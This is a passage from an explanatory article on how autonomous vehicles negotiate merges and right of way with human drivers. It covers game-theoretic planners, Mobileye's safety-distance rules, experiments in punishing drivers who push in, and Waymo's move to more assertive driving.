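d*R*ₐ/d*a* = ∂*R*ₐ/∂*a* + (∂*R*ₐ/∂*h*)(d*ĥ*/d*a*)

The first term is the direct effect of the change, and the second is its effect through the human's reaction. A moving-obstacle planner in effect sets d*ĥ*/d*a* to zero. Sadigh calculates it from the fact that, at the human's best response, no small change in *h* can raise *R*ₕ, so ∂*R*ₕ/∂*h* = 0. Differentiating that condition gives

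d*ĥ*/d*a* = −(∂²*R*ₕ/∂*h*²)⁻¹ (∂²*R*ₕ/∂*h*∂*a*)

The last factor is how much the AV's action changes the human's incentive to brake or steer. The factor before it depends on how much the human loses by departing from their preferred driving, so someone who strongly prefers one speed will react less to the same AV action.

### A merge with three options

In the table below, an AV in a lane that is ending is slightly ahead of a driver in the next lane. The AV can wait and merge behind the driver, edge over the line to show that it is coming, or merge at once. The rewards are invented and account for both delay and danger.

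| AV's action | Human's reward for holding speed | Human's reward for easing off | AV's reward if the human holds speed | AV's reward if the human eases off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | −2 | −6 | −1 |
| Edges over | −5 | −2 | −9 | −1 |
| Merges at once | −100 | −8 | −100 | −4 |

A moving-obstacle planner predicts that the driver will hold speed whatever the AV does. Its three options then score −6, −9 and −100, so it chooses the first, which is to wait. The leader-follower planner predicts that the driver will hold speed if the AV waits and slow down if it does anything else. The same options then score −6, −1 and −4, so it chooses the second, which is to edge over.

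Edging is also the safer choice if the prediction may be wrong. Suppose the driver has a probability *q* of holding speed regardless, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. Edging averages −1 − 8*q* for the AV, which is better than waiting unless *q* is above 62.5%. Merging at once averages −4 − 96*q*, which is worse than waiting once *q* exceeds about 2%. Edging is less risky because the AV can still retreat, much as Google's car could stop while creeping into a four-way stop.

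On a poster about the project, Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast in simulation. The AV merges behind the human driver when it treats them as a moving obstacle, and ahead of them when it predicts that they will brake.

Sadigh then tested whether real drivers react as predicted. Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control drives, the AV was rewarded for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the others, Sadigh added a reward for influencing the driver in a particular way. To slow the driver down, the AV merged in front of them. To make them change lanes, it straddled two lanes and left the third free. At a junction it backed up slightly, and the driver went first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

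All three effects were statistically significant. The drivers reacted in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted. This is good evidence that an AV can influence drivers, but weaker evidence that it will merge well, because in the slowing-down test the AV was rewarded for slowing the human, not for getting into the lane. In dense traffic, an AV must also handle several drivers at once. Sadigh calls this a larger limitation than the simplicity of the simulator, since it is unclear how to model many people who are all reacting to one another.

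### Attentive, selfish and generous drivers

One person's reward function will not fit everyone. In a second study, the AV considered two kinds of driver, attentive and distracted, and updated its belief about which it was facing:

new belief in a type ∝ old belief × probability that this type would react as the driver just did

Suppose the AV assigns equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, both types will probably hold their speed, so the AV can't tell which one it is facing. Now suppose it nudges towards the driver's lane, and that attentive drivers slow down 80% of the time and distracted drivers 20%. If the driver slows, there is an 80% chance that they are attentive. Sadigh rewarded the AV for reducing its uncertainty, so it probed drivers by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into a junction.

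Eight people drove both attentively and while distracted by a phone game. The AV identified whether they were paying attention more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. It also adapted to what it found, for example by returning to its own lane after nudging towards a distracted driver.

A driver may also see the AV perfectly well and still refuse to make room. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. They represent a driver's selfishness as an angle, *φ*, that sets the balance between the driver's own reward and the other party's:

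driver's utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other's reward

At 0° the driver cares only about their own reward. At 45° they weigh both drivers' rewards equally, and at 90° they care only about the other driver's. A driver with a negative angle gains from making the other worse off.

In the merge above, suppose the AV waits in its lane with its indicator on. If the driver eases off, they get −2 and the AV gets −1. If they hold their speed, they get 0 and the AV gets −6. The driver therefore eases off when −2 cos *φ* − sin *φ* is greater than −6 sin *φ*, or tan *φ* > 0.4, which means an angle above about 22°, so a selfish driver holds their speed and a driver at 45° opens a gap. If the AV sees the driver ease off, it raises its estimate of the angle and prepares to go.

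Schwarting and colleagues' AV does this continuously by comparing a driver's movements with those it would expect at different angles. It then predicts what everyone will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Including the angle reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%. Schwarting and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on recordings of motorway traffic, so no human driver reacted to their AV.

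An estimate of a driver's selfishness may be useful for prediction even if it is unfair to the driver. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making*, object that urgency heavily influences driving, so researchers should not judge a person's ethics from a few seconds of data. Someone rushing to a hospital, for example, would look selfish. The AV may not need to know the reason to predict the next three seconds, but a company that stored the estimate and used it the following week would be treating behavior from one rushed trip as a character trait.

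An AV that waits for drivers who seem selfish and merges ahead of those who seem generous also gives people a reason to seem selfish. A driver who learns this can seem selfish just by holding their speed for a second or two. Schwarting's method would then make the AV better at recognising drivers who will push in and more willing to let them.

The AV can also be given a different goal. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that Sadigh's AV maximises its own reward, while people often slow down to let others in. In the paper's scenario, an AV and a human driver must each move into the other's lane within a short stretch of road, and the AV plans for a collective reward. If the AV in the table simply added the driver's reward to its own, edging over would score −3, waiting −6 and merging at once −12, so it would still edge over. If edging over were impossible,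 it would wait, whereas an AV maximising only its own reward would merge at once and force the driver to brake.

### Mobileye's minimum distance

All these methods depend on a guess about how a person will behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, instead introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of limits that an AV must respect whatever its planner proposes. The limits are meant to ensure that the AV never causes a crash, provided that its sensors work and other drivers stay within certain bounds, such as a maximum rate of braking.

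The best-known limit is the distance to the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second when the front one brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared. The AV behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared.

1. While responding, the AV covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second.
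2. It then needs 16.5² ÷ (2 × 4) = 34.0 metres to stop.
3. The front car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 8) = 14.1 metres to stop.
4. The AV must therefore start at least 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres behind, or about 28.

With *v* for the speed of both cars, *ρ* for the response time, *a* for the acceleration, *b* for the gentle braking and *B* for the hard braking, the formula is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*² ÷ 2*B*

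Mobileye's researchers wanted to avoid overly defensive driving as well as crashes, and the last term helps with that. If the AV had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 42 metres. Assuming that the AV brakes gently has an even larger effect in the other direction, since 11 metres would be enough if it could count on braking at 8 metres per second squared. But a car that often brakes that hard is uncomfortable to ride in and likely to be hit from behind. The 28 metres therefore depend heavily on a policy about comfort and following traffic, which a company or regulator could set differently.

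### Why the gap fills up

At 15 metres per second, 28 metres is a gap of nearly two seconds. A five-metre car that cuts in 7.6 metres ahead of the AV, the median distance in the Waymo recordings, still has 15 metres in front of it, a one-second gap that many drivers accept in dense traffic. The AV is now 20 metres short of its required distance. If it slows by one metre per second, it restores that distance in about 20 seconds, which leaves room for another car to cut in.

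Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is responsible for any crash that follows, but the AV may not refuse them the space. One RSS rule is that right of way is given, not taken, so even an AV that has priority must give way if another driver fails to yield and the AV can avoid the collision. Other drivers can therefore predict that the AV will yield in the game of chicken, and the rule doesn't limit how many times it must do so.

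How much cut-ins delay an AV depends on the speed of the traffic. On a moving motorway, each cut-in in the example sets the AV back by 20 metres, or less than one and a half seconds. Ten of them would delay a passenger by about 14 seconds, which is annoying but doesn't justify risking a crash. At three metres per second, the required distance shrinks to 3.8 metres, which is too short for a whole car to fit into. But a driver can still push the nose of their car in, forcing the AV to stop, and the driver behind can do the same. In a slow queue at a closed lane, an AV could lose its turn to one car after another.

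An AV that has to merge is worse off because RSS also forbids it to cut in recklessly, so it must leave a safe distance behind it as well as in front. With the same figures for both cars, it needs a gap of 28 + 5 + 28 = 61 metres, or about four seconds of empty road. The traffic at the start of this section had gaps of 20 metres, so a planner with no model of how drivers react would again stop at the end of the lane, and RSS would formally justify that decision.

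However, the two approaches can work together. RSS forbids the AV from merging when that would leave the driver behind too close, but it allows the AV to signal that it wants to merge. The AV can switch on its indicator, match the speed of the next lane, move up to the lane line, and use a model like Sadigh's to predict who will make room. If a driver slows down and the gap grows to a safe size, the AV can merge; otherwise it waits. Using the prediction saves the AV some waiting, and the RSS limits still protect people if the prediction is wrong. The AV would still merge less often than a human driver, who accepts much smaller gaps.

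### When the driver does not follow

Sadigh acknowledges that her model of the human would not work well in adversarial situations. The AV assumes that it leads and the human follows, but a driver who has worked out that the AV will retreat can hold their speed and leave the AV to respond. If the AV becomes convinced that the driver will not ease off, its rewards in the table are −6 for waiting, −9 for edging over and −100 for merging at once, so it waits. The driver then gets 0 instead of −2. Mathematically, either the AV or the driver can become the leader by committing first.

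An AV that kept expecting the driver to brake would be more dangerous, because it would keep moving over. Even small errors in its model of the driver can matter. Sadigh also looked for human driving that stayed close to the learned reward function but still led to a crash. With an error margin at a confidence level of 74%, she could rule out a collision during a lane change but not at a junction.

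*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) tested a version of Sadigh's planner in a more realistic merge. Twenty people drove in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets. In each trial, one car was on the motorway and the other on the slip road, and cruise control brought both to the start of the merging lane, where the drivers took over. Each person drove 40 trials, half against their partner and half against the AV. The researchers told participants that the other driver would always be their partner and did not mention AVs, though the cars had different colours.

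Participants collided with the AV in 11 of 400 trials and with each other in 3 of 400. Scarì and colleagues found no significant difference, but nearly four times as many crashes with the AV is not reassuring. The car already on the motorway usually stayed ahead, whether a human or the AV was driving the other car. The researchers judged the AV's merging comparable to a human's by the usual measures.

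Participants spent significantly longer looking at the AV than at a human-driven car, which the researchers interpret as extra mental effort. They also reported feeling safe less often at the end of a merge with the AV. Both comparisons exclude the collisions, which were the worst encounters. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One wrote that the green car, an AV, "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the AVs "aggressive, reckless".

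When asked how they had adapted, seven of the 13 said they had become more cautious, for example by keeping a larger distance or letting the other car go first. Five had taken the initiative, and one of them would overtake as soon as the car's colour led them to expect trouble. These five went ahead of the AV because they found it erratic, not because they expected it to yield. These two motives would be hard to tell apart in a recording of real traffic.

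Some of these problems may come from how the researchers adapted the planner. They had to retune its reward weights for a new simulator, and participants complained of skidding and jerky acceleration, which are problems with vehicle control more than with negotiation. The headsets also showed no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to see the other car. The result is still a reason not to judge a planner only by who merged first and whether anyone crashed.

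### Influence or manipulation?

Sadigh and colleagues write that their AV's actions "purposefully change human state". Human drivers also do this when they switch on an indicator to get another driver to make room, and few people would call that manipulation. Edging towards the line is similar because it works by showing the other driver what the AV intends to do, and that driver can still refuse.

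Braking in front of someone to find out whether they are paying attention is harder to defend, because it makes them react as if there were a hazard when the only purpose is to collect information about them. Sadigh found that the AV's ordinary reward for safety did not restrain it enough, and in some of her experiments it came dangerously close to the human's car or collided with it. In many places, a person who brake-tested strangers to learn their driving style would be breaking the law.

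The AV's designers also decide what its influence on drivers is for. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), an overview of the work, presents the aim as guiding drivers towards safer outcomes. But the formula works equally well for any reward, as the experiment in slowing drivers down shows. In the merging example, the driver loses two units by edging over, and the AV avoids losing five. That seems fair for one merge, and another car may later do the same for the driver. But a fleet that gained a second from every driver it met would take a great deal of time in total from people who never agreed to it. Planning for a collective reward is a partial safeguard, because it counts the driver's loss in full.

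### Newer planners and how their designers tested them

Wang and colleagues' planner assigns each road user an area of road where they have the right of way, and penalises the AV for entering someone else's. This makes the AV responsible for behaving well, without requiring it to estimate how selfish other drivers are. Wang and colleagues also criticise "responsibility-first" approaches for relying on legally assigned duties when people often break the rules. This criticism is only partly fair to Mobileye, whose right-of-way rule exists to handle drivers who do not yield. In simulation, Wang and colleagues report a 41.8% longer minimum time gap to other vehicles and a 2.5% higher average speed.

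Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, drop the assumption that the AV leads. Their planner searches for a pair of plans, one for each car, in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own plan. It measures how much each driver could still gain by switching and tries to reduce the total to zero. Each car's options depend on the other's, because the two plans together must not lead to a collision. The planner found a solution in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to use while driving.

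The researchers tested the planner on an autonomous Renault Zoé at a junction on a test track near Versailles, where the AV and a human-driven car approached from opposite directions and both turned left. In one run, the AV slowed to about two metres per second and crossed just after the human without stopping. In the other, it went first while the human was still far away. These runs show that the planner works on a real car, but neither involved much conflict over who would go first. The planner also assumes that the human weighs safety, comfort and travel time much as the AV does, so a driver determined to go first would be a harder test.

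| Planner | How it deals with the other driver | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Predicts the best response to each of the AV's plans | 10 drivers in a simulator, and later 20 in Delft |
| Schwarting and colleagues | Estimates how selfish the driver is | Simulation and recorded traffic |
| Wang and colleagues | Penalises the AV for entering others' right of way | Simulation |
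| Naidja and colleagues | Solves for both cars' plans together | One human-driven car on a test track |

Scarì and colleagues found that researchers had tested few planners thoroughly with people. Two lane-changing studies they reviewed reported only single trials. Hang and colleagues had human drivers share a simulated road with an AV that was changing lanes, but mostly compared the AV's driving with that of people doing the same manoeuvre. One of the most thorough studies, by Li and colleagues, had 24 people meet an AV at simulated junctions, asked them about safety and comfort, and recorded their brain activity. Each person met the AV only three times, too few to learn whether it gives way when a driver refuses to.

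## Punishing drivers who push in

Drivers who repeatedly meet the same planner learn to resist it. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met an AV 36 times. The AV used a leader-follower planner that was rewarded for slowing people down. This worked at first, but by the last encounters the online participants passed the AV more often and those in the simulator got further along the road. Participants earned points for making progress and faced no later penalty for refusing to yield.

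*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an AV designed at Brown University. If a driver pushes in, the AV penalizes that driver at their next encounter.

### Why the next encounter matters

Game theorists call a series of encounters between the same players a repeated game. If a driver and an AV will meet again, the AV can punish the driver next time for pushing in. If pushing in gains the driver *g* today but carries a probability *p* of losing *L* later, it leaves the driver worse off on average when *pL* is greater than *g*.

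The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, they can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the other could impose. Each cooperates because the other would punish a lapse, either forever or just long enough to wipe out the gain. The outcome doesn't have to be fair, so an arrangement in which the AV always waits can be stable, just as taking turns can.

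Punishing a driver also sets the AV back. An AV that blocks a narrow bridge to delay a driver, for example, is stuck there too. Cooper and colleagues therefore looked for the response that punishes the driver enough while setting the AV back as little as possible.

### The cheapest sufficient punishment

They call this response a Stackelberg punishment, after the leader-follower game. The AV commits to a policy *π*, and the driver makes the best response to it, *r*(*π*). *V*ₐ and *V*ₕ are the average payoffs to the AV and the human, and *θ* is a cap on what the human may get:

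*π̂* = the *π* that maximises *V*ₐ(*π*, *r*(*π*)), provided that *V*ₕ(*π*, *r*(*π*)) ≤ *θ*

Suppose an AV and a driver reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. The payoffs below are in cents, with the AV's first. They are invented but resemble those in the researchers' game.

| AV's policy | Driver waits | Driver enters the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 8, 8 | 10, 12 |
| Crosses at normal speed | 12, 10 | 5, 5 |
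| Crosses slowly | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Parks on the bridge | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The driver does best to enter if the AV gives way, and to wait if it crosses at either speed. Without a cap on the driver's payoff, the AV would cross at normal speed and earn 12 cents. With a cap of 2 cents, only crossing slowly and parking keep the driver's payoff within the cap, and the AV crosses slowly because that earns it 4 cents, while parking earns it 0. With a cap of 6 cents, the AV can choose between the two speeds with equal probability, which gives the driver 6 cents on average and the AV 8.

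To see whether a cap of 2 cents would deter drivers from pushing in, suppose the AV has priority but backs off if challenged. The driver gets 10 cents by waiting and 12 by pushing in. At the next encounter, a driver who waited can expect about 11 cents, since each side has priority half the time, but a driver who pushed in gets only 2. Pushing in therefore gains 2 cents now and costs 9 later, so it stops paying once the chance of meeting again is above 2 ÷ 9, or 22%.

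### The bridge experiment

Cooper and colleagues turned this into an online game for Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant used the arrow keys to drive across the bridge 20 times, with an AV coming the other way. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way, and this was the participant's car in half the rounds. Each round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took.

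In the control group, the AV respected the right of way but reversed off the bridge if the driver drove at it. In the other group, the AV did the same until the driver pushed in. In the next round, it took the bridge first, regardless of who had priority, and blocked it for about 18 seconds, long enough to limit the driver's earnings to 2 cents. It cooperated again after a round in which the driver respected the right of way. This AV also honked while a driver was forcing it back and throughout each round in which it punished the driver.

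Of the 18 people in the control group, 16 pushed in at least once, and all 16 did it again. Of the 37 in the punishment group, 31 pushed in at least once, and 17 of those 31 (55%) did it again. If the treatment had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise in fewer than two in a thousand experiments (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0016).

This is strong evidence that the treatment reduced repeat offences, but the size of the reduction is less certain. With only 31 people, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%. Most people in the punishment group stopped offending after a few rounds, and one wrote that whatever they gained "was quickly lost in the next round". Afterwards, 73% of the punishment group called their own driving fair, compared with 32% of the control group.

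The treatment combined the delay and the horn. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two, although participants' comments mostly mention the delay. They also found, informally, that without the horn people did not understand why the AV was behaving as it did.

A third group could usefully have faced an AV that stayed on the bridge when challenged but never retaliated. The control AV rewarded everyone who pushed in, and removing that reward might have stopped many of them without any punishment.

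### From one car to a fleet

In the game, the punishment always came in the next round. Suppose a city has 1,000 AVs, each of which remembers only its own encounters, and a driver meets one of them at random each day. The chance that tomorrow's AV is the one the driver cut off today is one in a thousand. To deter a driver who saves five seconds by pushing in, that AV would have to delay them by more than 5,000 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half, when they met again.

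Drivers don't face the same difficulty, because all 1,000 cars run the same software. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) treats each version of an AV's software as one fixed strategy that people learn from experience. A driver who finds that one car backs off learns something about the other 999 and can tell friends. In this sense, the fleet is a single player that meets the public thousands of times a day.

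The company's cars could also share a list of offenders' number plates, so that any of them could deliver the punishment. A delay of just over five seconds would then be enough in the example. But the company would have to identify members of the public and keep records of them.

Shared software also spreads errors. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* reported that Waymo's parked taxis woke residents near a San Francisco car park by honking at one another at night. The honking came from a feature meant to prevent collisions on the road, and Waymo updated all the cars to stop it, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. A badly tuned rule for punishing drivers could likewise delay people across a whole city, and they might never find out why.

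### Punishing the wrong person

In the bridge game, the software could determine exactly who had priority and who had broken the rule. On a street, a driver who cuts in may be lost or may not have seen the AV. In *System and Method for Detecting Bullying of Autonomous Vehicles While Driving*, a patent application assigned to Panasonic, Lawrenson, Nolan and colleagues (2019) accept that what looks like bullying may be the result of inexperience or a faulty vehicle.

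Even an accurate detector would punish many innocent drivers if deliberate offences were rare. As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 1,000 encounters involve a driver who pushes in on purpose, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 18 offenders and 49 innocent drivers, so nearly three-quarters of the punishments would be undeserved. Identifying offenders by number plate could also lead to the wrong person being punished, because someone else in the household may be driving the car the next day.

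An AV that punishes a driver who doesn't deserve it can start a feud. The driver sees the AV take the bridge out of turn, concludes that AVs are rude, and pushes in front of the next one, which then has a real reason to punish. This is a realistic worry because people in other experiments have given up their own money to punish machines that treated them unfairly.

Blocking a road for 18 seconds also punishes everyone queuing behind the offender, possibly including an ambulance crew. An angry driver may try to squeeze past. Cooper and colleagues leave open how their method would work with a real car's safety systems.

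The law is a further obstacle. In many places, it is illegal to obstruct traffic on purpose, as the punishing AV did. It also took the bridge when the human had the right of way, breaking the rule it was meant to enforce. NHTSA treated Tesla's decision to have its cars roll through stop signs as a safety defect, and would probably take a similar view of software written to obstruct people.

Supporters of punishment can point out that drivers already enforce customs on each other, by honking or by closing a gap to someone who has jumped a queue. The police rarely act on such behavior, so the customs might not last without some informal enforcement. But a company whose cars punished drivers would be deciding whom to punish while having a financial interest in the result, and it could act on those decisions with thousands of cars. Drivers would have no chance to give their side beforehand or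 to appeal afterwards.

It is reasonable to distinguish withholding a favour from taking away a right. Nobody is entitled to have an AV open a gap for them in a queue, so an AV can refuse to do so for a driver who has just cut it off without wronging them. But if the AV takes the bridge when it is that driver's turn, it takes away a right.

### Refusing to yield out of turn

An AV that keeps its place when it has priority takes away the gain from pushing in. It doesn't have to remember drivers, read number plates or judge motives. In the table, a driver who enters the bridge when the AV has priority gets 12 if the AV gives way but 5 if it crosses anyway. The AV still has to brake for a driver who keeps coming, but it can stop where it is instead of reversing.

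The evidence from the road is encouraging but indirect. At all-way stops, human drivers went out of turn ahead of Waymo's cars less often than ahead of Lyft's, which were more hesitant, though the two companies' cars also drove in different places. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's cars had since begun to yield less readily.

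### Varying the response

Designers might make an AV harder to exploit by making it less predictable. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a drone that crossed paths with 11 people carrying blocks across a room. When the drone varied how close a person could come before it retreated, it spent significantly less time backing away than a drone that always retreated at the same distance.

Random variation did not work as well for cars. In a simulator, 20 people met AVs with three different planners, 60 times each. People still learned to get round the leader-follower planner when it included random noise. A planner that modelled how each driver was adapting kept its influence, but participants found it harder to predict. Its goal was to slow people down, so the result shows that software can keep influencing drivers, but not that it can get them to treat AVs fairly.

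Unpredictability can also backfire. Karabag and colleagues had 24 people approach a simulated junction where an AV stopped for them with a fixed probability. Drivers who didn't stop got one point. Those who stopped got two if the AV also stopped and none if it didn't, so stopping earned more on average only if the AV stopped more than half the time. The AV got two points when it went and the driver stopped, but lost eight when both went and it had to brake hard.

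If drivers had known the probabilities, an AV that stopped 60% of the time would have averaged 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for one that stopped 75% of the time and 0.2 for one that stopped 90% of the time. In practice, the 60% car did worse than both and lost points overall. Each person met it only 15 times, which left about a one-in-five chance that it would stop less than half the time. Some drivers would then reasonably conclude that waiting for it was pointless. Only about eight people met each version, but the result is consistent with the argument for legibility.

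### Using the horn

Honking can let drivers know that they have taken someone else's turn, and it doesn't delay the traffic behind. Nobody seems to have tested whether honking alone reduces pushing in, since the bridge experiment combined it with the delay. Waymo (2016) said its cars would honk only when this made driving safer. Under that policy, a car could warn a driver who is drifting towards it but not reprimand the driver afterwards.

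Some people may also enjoy getting a reaction. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes people harassing cars that appeared to be driverless, in ways that ranged from playful to aggressive. Lawrenson and colleagues imagine a teenager making an AV swerve to impress friends. Someone like that would have more fun with an AV that honks and retaliates than with one that calmly carries on.

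### Recording and reporting

An AV films almost everything around it, so a company could leave punishment to the police. In the Panasonic design, software compares another vehicle's movements with stored patterns of bullying, such as tailgating. If the movements match a pattern, the software saves the evidence and the vehicle's identity, checks for earlier offences, and can report the driver to the police or an insurer.

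The design defines bullying too broadly. The software can treat an encounter as possible bullying just because it made the AV's journey less efficient, and can add the pattern to its list once it has recurred often enough. A driver who takes their own right of way also slows the AV down, so the software could treat that as bullying too.

Cameras on self-driving cars have helped the police with serious offences. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reported that Los Angeles police obtained Waymo footage of a hit-and-run by the driver of another car. But being filmed may do little to deter minor offences. Eric Meyhofer, who led Uber's self-driving unit, said in 2019 that people bullied its cars even though they were being filmed, according to Business Insider. He gave no figures, and drivers had little reason to fear footage that nobody sent to the police.

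In one experiment, a researcher rode the same bicycle in various outfits while a sensor measured how closely 5,690 vehicles passed. A vest marked "police", with a notice that he was filming, increased the average distance from 117 to 122 centimetres, according to Cycling Weekly's *Study finds hi-viz clothing has no effect on driver passing distances*. But the University of Bath's *Cyclists cannot stop drivers overtaking dangerously, research study suggests* reports that 1–2% of drivers passed within 50 centimetres whatever he wore. The warning had a small effect on ordinary drivers and no detectable effect on the most dangerous ones, and some of the effect may have come from the word "police" rather than the notice about filming.

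Reporting would be a stronger deterrent if it led to fines. In Wales, members of the public can send footage of bad driving to the police through Operation Snap. Cycling UK's *Is it worth submitting video footage of close passes?* stresses that the police must still prove careless or dangerous driving. Unlike automatic retaliation, this requirement protects drivers from a company's mistakes, but it would also leave many rude but lawful manoeuvres unpunished.

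Punishing drivers who push in means more surveillance. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, told Michigan Public (2026) that privacy problems arise if driverless-car companies use a duty to report as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only footage of apparent offences and deleting the rest within days. A shared list of people who had once driven rudely around an AV would be much harder to justify.

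## Waymo's move to assertive driving

For years, San Franciscans knew Waymo's cars for yielding. Bindley writes that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another car would let it go first, and would reliably let in a driver trying to get around a car turning left. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, avoided taking a Waymo downtown after once getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

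By the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving differently. One resident followed two Waymos through a tunnel and saw them change lanes at the same time, which she had never seen anyone do there. A pedestrian was surprised when a waiting Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown, although they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to alarm her.

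Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". An assertive car promptly takes its turn or an adequate gap instead of waiting for the conflict to clear. Ludwick explained that passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco if its cars had stayed passive.

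This argument is stronger for a larger fleet. Suppose a car hesitates for five seconds at a junction and holds up three drivers behind it. One such car is a minor nuisance, but if 1,000 cars each do this 100 times a day, other drivers lose more than 400 hours a day in total. These numbers are invented, but they show why a habit that was tolerable in a small test fleet may not be tolerable in a large taxi service. The argument holds even if nobody exploits the cars, because a car that waits too long still delays the people behind it.

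Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. A driver may not cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, he said, so the rules conflict. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

The legal conflict is weaker than he suggests. California's rule against blocking traffic makes an exception for a driver who has to stop to comply with the law, so on a strict reading the car should wait behind the truck. Custom is a better defence for going round it. Drivers behind the Waymo expect it to go, and the truck may not move for 20 minutes. The experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed accepted crossing a double yellow line to pass a slow cyclist, and the case for passing a stationary truck is stronger, because waiting behind it stops the journey altogether. The detour still puts oncoming drivers at risk, so the car has to see far enough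 ahead to be sure it won't force anyone to brake.

### How the software learns from people

A company can make a car more assertive by changing a setting or by training its software on examples of human driving. Waymo's researchers have published work on learning from such examples since 2018, when Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described a neural network called ChauffeurNet. They trained it to imitate about 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation alone was not enough. The human drivers had rarely got into trouble, so the network had few examples of how to recover. The researchers added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, along with penalties for colliding or leaving the road.

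In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained software on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the software is trained in simulation and rewarded for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the most difficult scenarios, the combination failed 38% less often than imitation alone.

Both papers describe research models, not the software in Waymo's taxis today, so they don't explain where the new style came from. But they do suggest a problem with training a model to imitate human drivers. Recordings of San Francisco traffic include drivers who sensibly go round a truck and drivers who roll through stop signs. A model that imitates them learns both habits unless something else in its training discourages one. A penalty for collisions would not discourage rolling stops, because most of them end without a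 collision.

### Sightings and a police stop

The best-documented violation from 2025 is a U-turn in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. One night in September, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for drunk drivers and talking about how human Waymos had begun to seem when one made a U-turn in front of them at a junction with a no-U-turn sign. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's loudspeaker and promised to look into it. The officers could not write a ticket because Californian police had no power at the time to cite a driverless car.

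The U-turn broke a clear traffic rule. No other driver needed the car to turn there, and the software may have missed the sign, so the incident is weak evidence about Waymo's new driving style.

Behaviour at a four-way stop is closer to an informal norm. Bindley describes a Waymo in Pacific Heights that set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Human drivers often do this. The first car is already holding up the cross traffic, so if both go straight on, the second delays nobody and the junction clears sooner. The same Waymo then changed lanes without indicating, which has no such benefit and makes the car harder for other drivers to predict. Bindley's account covers one car on one day, so it can't show how often Waymos do either.

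The evidence that Waymo's cars make rolling stops is even weaker. Cossette Drossler, who also lives in Pacific Heights, had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a junction without quite stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. The friend may have been mistaken, since a half-second stop is easy to miss, or the car may not have behaved as designed. A record of the car's speed would show whether it stopped. If Waymo's account is right, its policy differs from that of Tesla, which deliberately allowed rolling stops for 15 months.

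Drossler makes rolling stops herself. She doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that comes to a full stop on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust one to judge when rolling through would be safe.

### School buses

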